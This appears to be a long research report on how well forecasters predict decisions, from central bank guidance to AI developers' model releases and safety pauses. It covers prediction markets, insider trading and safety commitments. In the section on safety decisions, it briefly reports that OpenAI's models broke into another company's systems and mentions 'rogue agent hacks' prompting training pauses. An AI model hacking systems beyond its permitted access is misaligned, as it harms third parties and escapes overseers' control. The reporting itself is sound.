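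Guidance makes everyone's forecasts more accurate without giving anyone special insight, so expertise adds less. If a central bank raises, holds and cuts its rate equally often, someone who knows nothing else will be right a third of the time. If the bank also announces its plans and keeps to them 95% of the time, anyone who repeats the announcements will be right 95% of the time. An expert who could foresee every change of plan would gain only another five percentage points.

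A central bank has good reason to do what it has said it will do. Ben Bernanke, then a Fed governor, argued in 2004 that predictable decisions reduced risk and volatility in financial markets. A bank that wants to avoid surprising traders may even hesitate to depart from what they expect, in which case the forecast helps bring about the decision.

Plans also change when circumstances change. *Kites and Quails* (2023) gives the probabilities implied by futures prices before the Fed's March 2023 meeting. On Friday 10 March, they were 60% for a quarter-point rise, 40% for a half-point rise and zero for no change. Two American banks had failed by the end of that weekend. Within days, the probability of a half-point rise had fallen to zero and that of no change had risen to over a third. The perfect record on Kalshi is for the day before a meeting, when traders have seen nearly all such news.

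### Rivals' reactions and takeovers

In three exploratory studies, Montgomery, Moore and Urbany (2005, *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*) found that managers thought about what competitors had done and might do, but rarely about how competitors would react to their decisions. Competitive intelligence specialists and other experienced managers who reviewed the findings attributed them less to the effort of predicting reactions than to a belief that it brings little benefit, because information about rivals is hard to get and their behaviour is uncertain.

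In *Perceiving Competitive Reactions*, Montgomery and Clark studied teams playing Markstrat2, a business simulation. The teams reported when they had reacted to competitors and whether they thought competitors had reacted to them. Their perceptions of competitors' reactions were generally inaccurate, and teams that missed a reaction performed worse. The study tested how well teams recognised past reactions, not how well they predicted future ones, but people who can't tell whether a rival has reacted will find it hard to learn when the next reaction is likely.

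Neither study shows whether experts predict rivals better than novices do, and neither deals with takeovers. In principle, whether an announced takeover will be completed is a more manageable question, because the terms are public and the deal eventually either closes or fails. The target's share price also contains a forecast. If the shares would be worth $40 without the deal, the offer is $50 in cash and they now trade at $48, then

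implied probability of completion = (48 − 40) ÷ (50 − 40) = 80%.

The figure is rough because nobody knows exactly what the shares would be worth without the deal, and hopes of a higher bid can push the price up. A high hit rate would also be weak evidence of skill if most announced deals were completed anyway. Specialists would show skill by being better at identifying the deals that will fail than novices or forecasts based on the share price. A hostile bid, such as Alltel's for CenturyTel, is harder to forecast because the target has not agreed to anything.

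### Three conditions that seem to help

These studies suggest that decisions are easier to forecast when there are many comparable cases, when feedback is quick, and when the decision maker announces its plans and keeps to them. This is an inference from comparing the studies, since none of them varied all three conditions.

The best evidence on comparable cases comes from the six-fact model. In 2002 it could be trained on eight years of decisions by the same nine justices, but by 2024 the current justices had sat together for only two earlier terms. Stiglitz trained one version of the model on those two terms alone and another on decisions since 2010. The first was right about 70% of the time and the second 72%, and neither beat the always-reverse rule. A long record is much less useful if the people making the decisions have changed, although a single term is too little evidence to be sure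 of this.

Regular results let organisers find good forecasters. In FantasySCOTUS, following the player with the best record so far gave the right prediction 65.7% of the time, and 72.8% when only players who had predicted at least five cases were considered. Regular results may also help players improve, but these figures don't measure whether they do.

Announced plans probably matter most to forecast accuracy. Supreme Court forecasters have plenty of past cases and get their results within months, yet in 2024 the crowd only narrowly beat a rule that requires no knowledge of the case. Fed forecasters have the same advantages but also get guidance from the Fed, which made a measurable difference to accuracy while the Fed's job stayed much the same. The usefulness of an announcement depends on how often the decision maker has done what it announced, whether the announcement is a central bank's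 guidance or an AI company's release date.

Other differences between the settings could explain part of the pattern. Many Fed meetings end with no change, as did many of the situations Canadian intelligence analysts were asked about. The Supreme Court, by contrast, hears disputes that lower courts and negotiations have failed to settle. The Fed also gains little from surprising forecasters, whereas a company in a price war or a government preparing an attack may gain a great deal from surprise and so has a reason to make misleading announcements.

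## Forecasts of AI developers' release decisions

AI companies release new models several times a year, so forecasters get plenty of practice and soon learn whether they were right. But unlike the Fed, which sets its meeting dates far ahead, the companies seldom commit to a release date early, and they can postpone a launch or rename a product at the last minute. Forecasters predicted the month of GPT-5's release fairly well a few weeks in advance, but they were badly wrong about "Claude 5", which they first expected too early and then too late.

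Most of the dated forecasts come from Metaculus and prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet real money, and Manifold, where they bet play money. A Polymarket contract pays a dollar if it wins, so its price in cents is the implied probability in percent.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* required a broad official release, free or at a reasonable price, and excluded test versions. Because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he was not sure the model would be called GPT-5, the rule allowed another name as long as OpenAI made clear that this was the model everyone had been expecting.

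On 12 July, Manifold traders put the chance of GPT-5 being released at 24% before August and 75% before September, which implies a 51% chance of a release in August. In the week of the launch, Polymarket traders put the chance of a release by 10 August at 75%, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*.

Metaculus asked forecasters for a date instead of a yes or no. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) drew forecasts from 1,229 people, and their final median was 14 August 2025, a week after the actual announcement. A smaller question, *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024), had a final median of 12 August.

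The larger crowd was probably a little lucky. It had put a quarter of its probability on dates up to 30 July. If that was still its forecast on 7 August, many people had not updated their answers after those dates passed. Removing the dates that had already passed would move the median to around the beginning of September.

The crowd's forecasts were also much less accurate over the whole life of the question, which opened in March 2023, than at the end. The crowd's baseline score was 7.0, on a scale where spreading the probability evenly over all possible dates scores zero. Most of the accuracy presumably came late, when OpenAI was already preparing the launch.

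Another Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), ended with a forecast of 99.9%. It resolved on 8 August, the day after the launch, so the final forecast may only reflect news of the launch.

Forecasts made a year or more ahead are a harder test. On lbiii's Metaculus question about when GPT-6 would be released, the median forecast in late 2025 was 9 March 2027. OpenAI had released GPT-6 models by the beginning of December 2026, so the median was at least three months too late. However, only 16 people had made forecasts, and together they gave a 25% chance of a release before 26 September 2026.

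### "Claude 5"

Anthropic had numbered its Claude models 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. In early February 2026, leaks suggested that it was about to release Claude Sonnet 5, and traders in one market put the chance of a "Claude 5" by 31 March at about 86%. Traders on Manifold's *Claude 5 (Anthropic) release date* could bet on separate deadlines of 4, 5, 6 and 8 February, which shows that some people thought the launch might come within days.

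Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 instead, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February. It had not released Claude 5 by the end of March, so the 86% forecast was wrong. Manifold settled its contract for that deadline as "No". Polymarket's equivalent contract was priced at about 3% in late March, according to *Will Claude 5 be released by March 31, 2026?*. The price was zero on 25 April, according to Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?*, which tracks Polymarket prices.

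Traders disagreed about what had gone wrong. One thought the leak was genuine but Anthropic had delayed the model. Another repeated a theory that Opus 4.6 was really the new Sonnet, which Anthropic had renamed so it could charge more. If so, the traders had correctly predicted the launch but lost money because the model's name had changed.

The name mattered because Polymarket's rule required a model that was either called Claude 5 or "recognized as a successor to Claude 4", as Claude 3 had been to Claude 2. A Claude 4.5 or similar did not qualify, however much better it was than Claude 4. The model also had to be open to the general public. An open waiting list met this condition, but a closed trial did not.

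After the false alarm, traders became much more cautious. On 25 April, Orrery showed a 17% chance of a Claude 5 by 30 June, down from about 40% a week earlier. On 13 May, Polymarket's *Claude 5 released by…?* still showed only 18%. By 8 June, the price of a similar contract implied a 62% chance of a release before July, according to *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?*, a page run by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare.

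Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the next day. According to Struct's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 12 2026*, Polymarket's 30 June contract was trading at 100% by 10 June, so traders had no doubt that Fable 5 counted as Claude 5.

The wording of Manifold's *Will Claude 5 be released before June 1?* (2026) could have led to an argument. The question required a model "officially named" Claude 5, and gave Claude 5 Sonnet and Claude 5 Opus as acceptable variants. Claude Fable 5 launched about a week after the deadline, so nobody had to decide whether it was a variant too.

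On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after a directive from the US government, according to Struct's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by* (2026). Polymarket's contract depended only on whether the public would get access by the deadline, so the suspension did not affect the traders. A company that had planned to build a product on the model that summer needed forecasts of both the government's decision and Anthropic's.

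The table lists the forecasts for specific deadlines. It includes GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026 (Miller, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*, 2026).

| Event | Date of forecast | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 before August 2025 | 12 July 2025 | 24% | Not released in time |
| GPT-5 before September 2025 | 12 July 2025 | 75% | Released on 7 August |
| GPT-5 by 10 August 2025 | Week of the launch | 75% | Released on 7 August |
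| Claude 5 by 31 March 2026 | Early February 2026 | About 86% | Not released in time |
| GPT-5.5 by 23 April 2026 | A week earlier | 64% | Released on 23 April |
| Claude 5 by 30 June 2026 | 25 April 2026 | 17% | Released on 9 June |
| Claude 5 before July 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 62% | Released on 9 June |

The 86% and 17% forecasts had Brier scores of 0.74 and 0.69, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Both were worse than a 50% forecast, which would have scored 0.25. But events with a 17% chance happen about one time in six, and people remember the Claude 5 contracts because the outcomes were surprising. Seven forecasts about three products are too few to show how accurate release markets are in general.

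Counting correct answers over many deadlines would also be misleading. By 9 May 2026, Manifold had settled 15 successive deadlines for Claude 5's release, starting with August 2025, all as "No". Someone who always answered "not yet" would have been right every time without knowing anything about Anthropic, and would then have failed to predict the launch.

### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release lets anyone download a model and run it on their own computers. Because the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards, deciding whether to release it this way is more consequential than choosing a launch date, but far fewer people seem to have made forecasts about it that can be scored.

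The State of AI Report, an investor-run annual review that grades its own predictions, predicted in 2025 that a major AI lab would return to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the US administration. A year later it marked the prediction correct because Poolside and NVIDIA had released open-weight models and Reflection had promised to do so.

That grade is generous. Poolside is a much smaller developer than OpenAI or Google, and the releases don't show that either company was trying to please the administration, so a stricter judge could have called the prediction half right. The forecasters also didn't attach a probability to the prediction, so we can't tell from it how sure they were.

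Two open Metaculus questions cover models trained with far more computing power than GPT-4, and they separate open-weight releases from releases in general. The forecasts appear on the page for lbiii's question. For a model trained with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, the median date was May 2029 for a release of any kind and December 2031 for a release with publicly downloadable weights. Forecasters therefore seemed to expect open-weight developers to catch up, or a leading company to publish its weights, about two and a half years after the first release.

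For a million times as much computing power, however, the median for a downloadable model was April 2032, two months before the median for any release. This order is impossible because making a model downloadable is a form of release. It probably arose because the medians come from different small groups, with 21 people answering one question and 11 the other. A delay of two and a half years calculated from the same groups is therefore not very reliable either.

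### Leaks, hints and inside information

Market prices close to a launch reflect information that has little to do with judgment about how companies behave. The price of the contract on GPT-5.5's release by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% within a week. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, attributed the rise to a leak from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In early June, after people noticed the name "claude-fable-5" in lists of models, somebody opened the Manifold question *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026), which resolved "Yes" on 9 June.

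Both of those leaks were right, but the Sonnet 5 leak in February had misled traders. The background text of Manifold's market on a release before June still wrongly stated that Claude Sonnet 5 had launched on 3 February, and gave its price. On 25 March that market stood at 48%, though only three people had traded in it.

Forecasters also use hints from companies. Digital Money Box attributed confidence in an August launch of GPT-5 partly to remarks by Altman. Such hints resemble a central bank's guidance, but an AI company loses much less than a central bank does by departing from them. It may also want to keep a rival unsure of its plans, or to draw attention away from a rival's launch.

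Some traders may know a release date in advance. In early 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report that did not identify the employee's trades. The WIRED report also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 bets from 60 accounts as suspicious. Some of those bets were on the release dates of GPT-5 and of Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

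Unusual Whales considered factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. A newcomer who made one large, lucky bet would look much like an employee trading on confidential information, so the 77 are only suspects. In a separate case, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, announced charges against a software engineer accused of using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. That case concerned search rankings, not a model release.

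Semafor approached more than 100 businesses for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) and found that few had explicit rules on such trading. OpenAI was one of the exceptions. The contract that Solflare listed banned anyone with confidential information from trading. It also banned employees of the organisation that would confirm the outcome, but named that organisation as OpenAI even though the contract was about an Anthropic model.

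Bets by insiders make a market price a more accurate forecast but weaker evidence of how well outsiders can forecast. If a Polymarket price of 75% in the week of a launch partly reflects bets by OpenAI staff, it isn't evidence that outsiders can predict OpenAI's decisions. Outsiders also can't easily tell what information a price is based on. The 86% for Claude 5 in February came during a wave of leaks, but anyone watching only the price couldn't have distinguished it from one set by well-informed employees.

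Prices in small markets may also be inconsistent with each other. On 8 June, Solflare showed a 99% chance of a Claude 5 before September, 88% before October and 94% before November, although the chance of a release can't fall as the deadline gets later. At those prices, a trader could have paid 88 cents for "Yes" on the October deadline and one cent for "No" on the September deadline, and been certain to get back at least a dollar. Traders had not yet done this enough to correct the prices, possibly because the prices came from old trades and nobody was still offering to deal at them.

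Two markets can also disagree. On 9 May, Manifold traders put the chance of a Claude 5 release before September at 47%. Four days later, the price on Polymarket implied an 81% chance of a release by the end of September. The extra month may explain some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it. People had traded only about $18,000 on Polymarket's September contract, compared with more than $400,000 on its May contract.

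### Reasoning from past releases

Some traders used base rates in their comments on Manifold's market. After the release of Opus 4.6, one automated trader argued that a Claude 5 by June was unlikely because a new generation usually arrives six to 12 months after the current flagship. Another trader objected that, by this reasoning, every minor update would delay the next major release by another six to 12 months.

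The objection is a good one, because the automated trader counted from the release of the latest product, and Anthropic could have started developing the next generation months earlier. Counting from one major generation to the next would have avoided this error but left only a few intervals to learn from.

AI agents also took part in the discussion, including some that ran on Claude. One estimated that Claude 5 would arrive in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest, and more likely in 2027. In another post, a group of three Claude agents claimed that Anthropic had skipped Claude 4 and gone from 3.5 to 4.5, and a human trader corrected them. Running on Claude evidently gave these agents no useful knowledge of Anthropic's plans. The comments show that some of the opinions behind a market price now come from software, though they are too few to measure how well AI systems forecast.

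### AI specialists and generalists

The best comparison of AI specialists with generalists comes from the 2022 existential risk tournament described earlier, which had 169 participants, both specialists and superforecasters. By 2025, researchers could score 38 of its 172 questions. Specialists answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

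Members of the educated public did far worse, with an average score that would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants. Both results match Tetlock's earlier work. Individual specialists and superforecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

On AI the specialists did look better. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

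| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Specialists may have understood the technology better, or they may just have been more optimistic about progress in their own fields, which would make them look skilful in any field that happened to progress fast. The climate questions point to the second explanation. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Specialists also expected about twice as much carbon capture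 from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. The climate specialists were different people from the AI specialists, so this is only weak evidence.

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years (*Introducing LEAP*). In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of that forecast. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Each extra solution adds almost seven percentage points, which makes sudden jumps likely.

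Experts and superforecasters on the panel mostly gave similar answers, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. Expecting more progress doesn't always make a forecast more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters expected scores of around 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but the actual scores were nearer 80%.

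### Capabilities and company decisions

All these results concern what AI systems can do. LEAP did ask some questions that depend on company decisions, such as what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies will have a year's experience or less. The median expert expected 7.8% in 2040 and the median superforecaster 10%. For the world's data centre capacity in 2030, the median forecasts were 92 gigawatts among experts and 86 among superforecasters. But both outcomes combine thousands of decisions by many companies, so they behave more like trends than like one company's choice to launch a product. It is also too early to score these forecasts.

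No published study seems to have compared how accurately AI specialists and generalists forecast the same release decisions. The prediction markets don't allow this comparison because they don't record who is a specialist. The capability results can't replace such a study either. An AI researcher may know better than a generalist when a model will be good enough to release, but the date also depends on what rivals are about to launch, how much computing power the company can spare for customers, and what its managers want to call the product. A journalist who covers the company might know more about those things than a researcher does.

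Such a study would not be hard to run. In May 2026, Manifold listed 20 other AI release markets that could supply questions, covering companies such as Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Researchers could ask each group for probabilities at fixed times, such as six months, three months and one month before each deadline, and compare the results with a simple rule based on the company's past intervals between releases. The earliest forecasts would be the most informative, since leaks and insiders have more influence as a launch approaches. Researchers would also need to decide in advance which product names count, or they might end up measuring who best predicts how companies name their products.

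## Forecasts of AI developers' safety decisions

A prediction market on a model's release settles once the public can use the model. A decision to delay, restrict or pause for safety reasons is harder to observe, because a company can postpone a launch or a training run that outsiders never knew about. Anthropic made two prominent decisions of this kind in 2026. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of the first. The closest forecast of the second came from a prediction market, which gave a 40% probability to a slightly different event.

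### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model to date but did not offer it to the public, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). The model had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix such flaws first.

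Forecasters had been betting for months on when the public would get "Claude 5", but the markets had no separate option for a finished model judged too dangerous to sell. A trader who expected a restricted release could only bet on "No", the same bet as traders who thought the model was not ready or would have a different name.

Anthropic's record would have given forecasters conflicting evidence about whether it would hold back a model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a model card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, without also selling the model. But Anthropic had delayed at least one release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the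 model was.

The restriction was also shorter than it might have seemed in April, when Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this was less than three months later. A question such as "Will Anthropic withhold Mythos from the public?" would have been hard to settle, because the public got a similar model but not Mythos itself.

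### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted at least six more weeks to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and said it would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied by January.

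There had been plenty of signs. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a pause of several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman agreeing.

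On 10 October, Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). On 26 October, Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that it had "recently" chosen to delay the pre-training of a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the announcement, points out that the news was therefore five weeks old when it made headlines.

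The 40% may not count as a forecast of this decision. Traders were betting on a pause by 31 October, and postponing a training run planned for November is not obviously a pause by that date. Still, the 40% shows that traders took the possibility of a slowdown seriously before the filing. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which links AI news to relevant predictions, linked the delay only to predictions of when AI would reach certain abilities, not to any prediction of a delay.

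### Earlier forecasts of a pause

Several older questions asked whether a leading developer would pause for safety reasons, but they defined a pause differently. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) required a pause, of any length, of all training runs above a certain size, according to the rule reproduced in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause*. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* set a much lower bar. It would pay out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind paused development of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The price was 10% on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026), but people had traded only $4 in the previous 24 hours.

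In Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, delaying a product counted as well as halting training, but the company had to name safety as its main reason. It also had to have a stock market value above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. The table compares the three rules with what OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, ignoring the deadlines.

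| Forecast | Probability | Would the summer pauses have counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, all training runs above a certain size | 2.5% | Probably not, since OpenAI paused only some training |
| Kalshi, any development or research | 10% | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Manifold, a very large company | 25% | Unclear, since neither company was yet listed on the stock market |

If the Kalshi contract settled as "Yes", the 10% forecast in June gets a poor Brier score of 0.81 on the 0-to-1 scale. But the price may have reflected whether traders expected the New York Times to report a pause, rather than whether they expected one to happen. One trader had objected in January that companies routinely pause development over safety concerns, according to a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, which would make a pause almost certain. A broad rule might even count an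 interruption that lasted an afternoon, since Nolan reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools trigger an automatic pause if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes.

Two questions with earlier deadlines resolved "No". Metaculus users asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities (jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*), and none did. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) showed a 10% chance that at least three developers would jointly commit to limit their systems' capabilities before 2026. This did not happen either, according to Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*. Forecasters who expected no pause did well until the summer of 2026 and then badly, much like the traders who kept answering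 "not yet" about Claude 5.

### How often companies keep safety commitments

A forecaster might look for a base rate in how often AI companies have kept past promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed count. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments, including ones to test models before release and protect model weights. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

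The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%.

The results also varied widely between commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps to market them, but only two showed that they shared safety information with the government. The average score for the security of model weights is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, three met two each, and the remaining two can have met only one each, for a total of 8 out of 48, or about 17%.

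The 53% figure depends on public evidence, so it should not be read as the chance that a company will keep its next safety promise. A zero means that the researchers found no such evidence, and a company may protect its model weights well without describing how. Some points were also easy to get, since companies with no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures. Wang and colleagues also summarise an earlier review by MIT Technology Review, which relied on the companies' own answers and likewise found more progress on testing and labelling than on sharing information.

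The most important difference is that a company can meet most of the indicators with a document, a team or a partnership, while keeping a promise to delay a model may mean losing its lead over a rival. To forecast a delay, a forecaster would want to know how often companies have kept promises when doing so hurt their business. Wang and colleagues did not measure that, and a company could easily score high on their list and have a poor record on such promises, or the reverse.

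Companies also change their commitments. In 2023 Anthropic ranked models by AI Safety Level, or ASL, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having published everything it had promised about ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the policy in October 2024, and that the current version set capability thresholds for ASL-4. That version did not include the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023. People could fairly disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise or revised a policy.

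AI developers' safety commitments are meant to be revised. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. He argues that this may be the quickest way to develop workable safeguards. Forecasters should therefore treat a change of policy as a likely event in its own right. They could split the question of whether a company will keep a promise into two: whether a particular sentence will still be in its policy on a given date, and whether the company will have done what the sentence requires.

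Partial compliance causes similar trouble, because the judge of a yes-or-no question must call a partly kept promise either kept or broken. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits them with letting evaluators in but says the access falls short of the full promise.

Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them* shows how hard it can be to write a good question, even with great care. It asks whether the security commitments in Anthropic's 2023 safety policy will delay the development of more powerful systems by at least a month. The question's author and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, are to agree on the answer, with five named people as tie-breakers. One trader asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments. The author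 said that a delay caused by stricter ones would count, but that a mixture of changes would not. By October 2025 the price was 11%.

The November 2026 delay seems to count as a "Yes", since it lasted more than a month and was partly about security. But Amodei said that Anthropic had raised its standards beyond what it had previously required. Whether the 2023 promises caused the delay depends on what Anthropic would have done without them, and even its own staff might disagree about that.

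### One question in three forms

Suppose a developer declares that its newest model has crossed a risk threshold in its safety policy, and a business customer wants to know whether the launch will be late. A forecaster could get the question in any of three forms:

- **Single answer:** Will the developer postpone the general release by at least 30 days, mainly for safety reasons?
- **Percentage:** What is the probability that it will?
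- **Frequency:** In how many of 100 similar situations would a developer do so?

Suppose that developers have launched 40 comparable models and delayed three for safety reasons. Eight of the 40 launches, including all three delayed ones, followed a declared risk threshold. These counts are invented because nobody seems to have compiled the real ones. The table shows how two forecasters would answer if they used different reference classes.

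| Reference class | Single answer | Percentage | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launches (3 delays in 40) | No | 7.5% | 7 or 8 in 100 |
| Launches after a declared threshold (3 in 8) | No | 37.5% | 37 or 38 in 100 |

Switching from percentages to frequencies changes the forecast almost not at all, but switching the reference class makes the estimated probability of a delay five times as high. Asking for a single answer hides this disagreement, because both forecasters say "No". If the customer could spend $200,000 on a backup to avoid a $1 million loss from a late launch, the backup would be worth buying at any probability of delay above 20%. Only the second forecaster's estimate is high enough to justify buying it.

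In this example the narrower class is the better choice. If thresholds had nothing to do with delays, the chance that all three delays would fall among those eight launches is

(8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) = 0.0057,

or about 0.6%. The calculation is only fair if the forecaster chose the class before looking at the delays. Someone who tries enough ways of dividing 40 launches will eventually find one that puts all the delays together.

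The sample is also small. With three delays in eight launches, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. If a strict judge did not count one of the three as a delay because the company had never announced a launch date, the observed rate would fall from 37.5% to 25%. A sensible forecaster might therefore settle somewhat below 37.5%, but well above 7.5%.

Anyone counting actual cases would face many such disputes. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns. That looks like a delay, but whether it qualifies would depend on how long it lasted and whether OpenAI had declared a threshold. Mythos Preview could count as a delayed launch, a restricted launch or, if Fable 5 is a different product, a launch that never happened.

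The wording can still help if it specifies which cases to consider. The phrase "in how many of 100 launches after a declared risk threshold" gives every forecaster the same group of cases, whereas "100 similar situations", the phrase Green and Armstrong gave their students, leaves each person to choose the group. A percentage question could also name the group.

### What carries over from the older experiments

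As in the eight conflicts, a few AI developers react to each other's decisions. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more careful while trying not to fall so far behind that customers leave. Amodei regards six weeks as a substantial delay because leading US developers are often only a few months apart. A company loses less by pausing if it expects its rival to pause too, so forecasters should not treat the two companies' decisions as independent. If each has a 20% chance of pausing in a given period, and one company's pause raises the other's chance to 60%, the chance that both pause is 12%, compared with 4% if the decisions were independent.

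Forecasters of safety decisions also get poor feedback, as specialists in wars and strikes did. People who forecast releases learn the answer on launch day, but a decision to delay can be hard to observe from outside the company. Anthropic did not officially announce Mythos until April, and according to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held it back from February to June. Tech Trenches also notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date or will see the day training begins. Only Anthropic can therefore answer the question "Will Anthropic start pre-training by 31 January 2027?", even though its wording seems clear.

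The low hit rates of Green and Armstrong's experts are a weaker guide to Anthropic's decisions, because those experts did not know who the parties were. Anyone forecasting Anthropic can read its policies, Amodei's essays and the record of its earlier decisions. This should give people who follow the company an advantage that Green and Armstrong's experts lacked, though nobody has measured how large it is.

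Published policies could in principle make AI developers' decisions easier to forecast, as guidance did for the Federal Reserve's. They help less at present because companies can revise the policies and judge their own compliance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. His concern is safety, but such a rule would also make developers easier to forecast.

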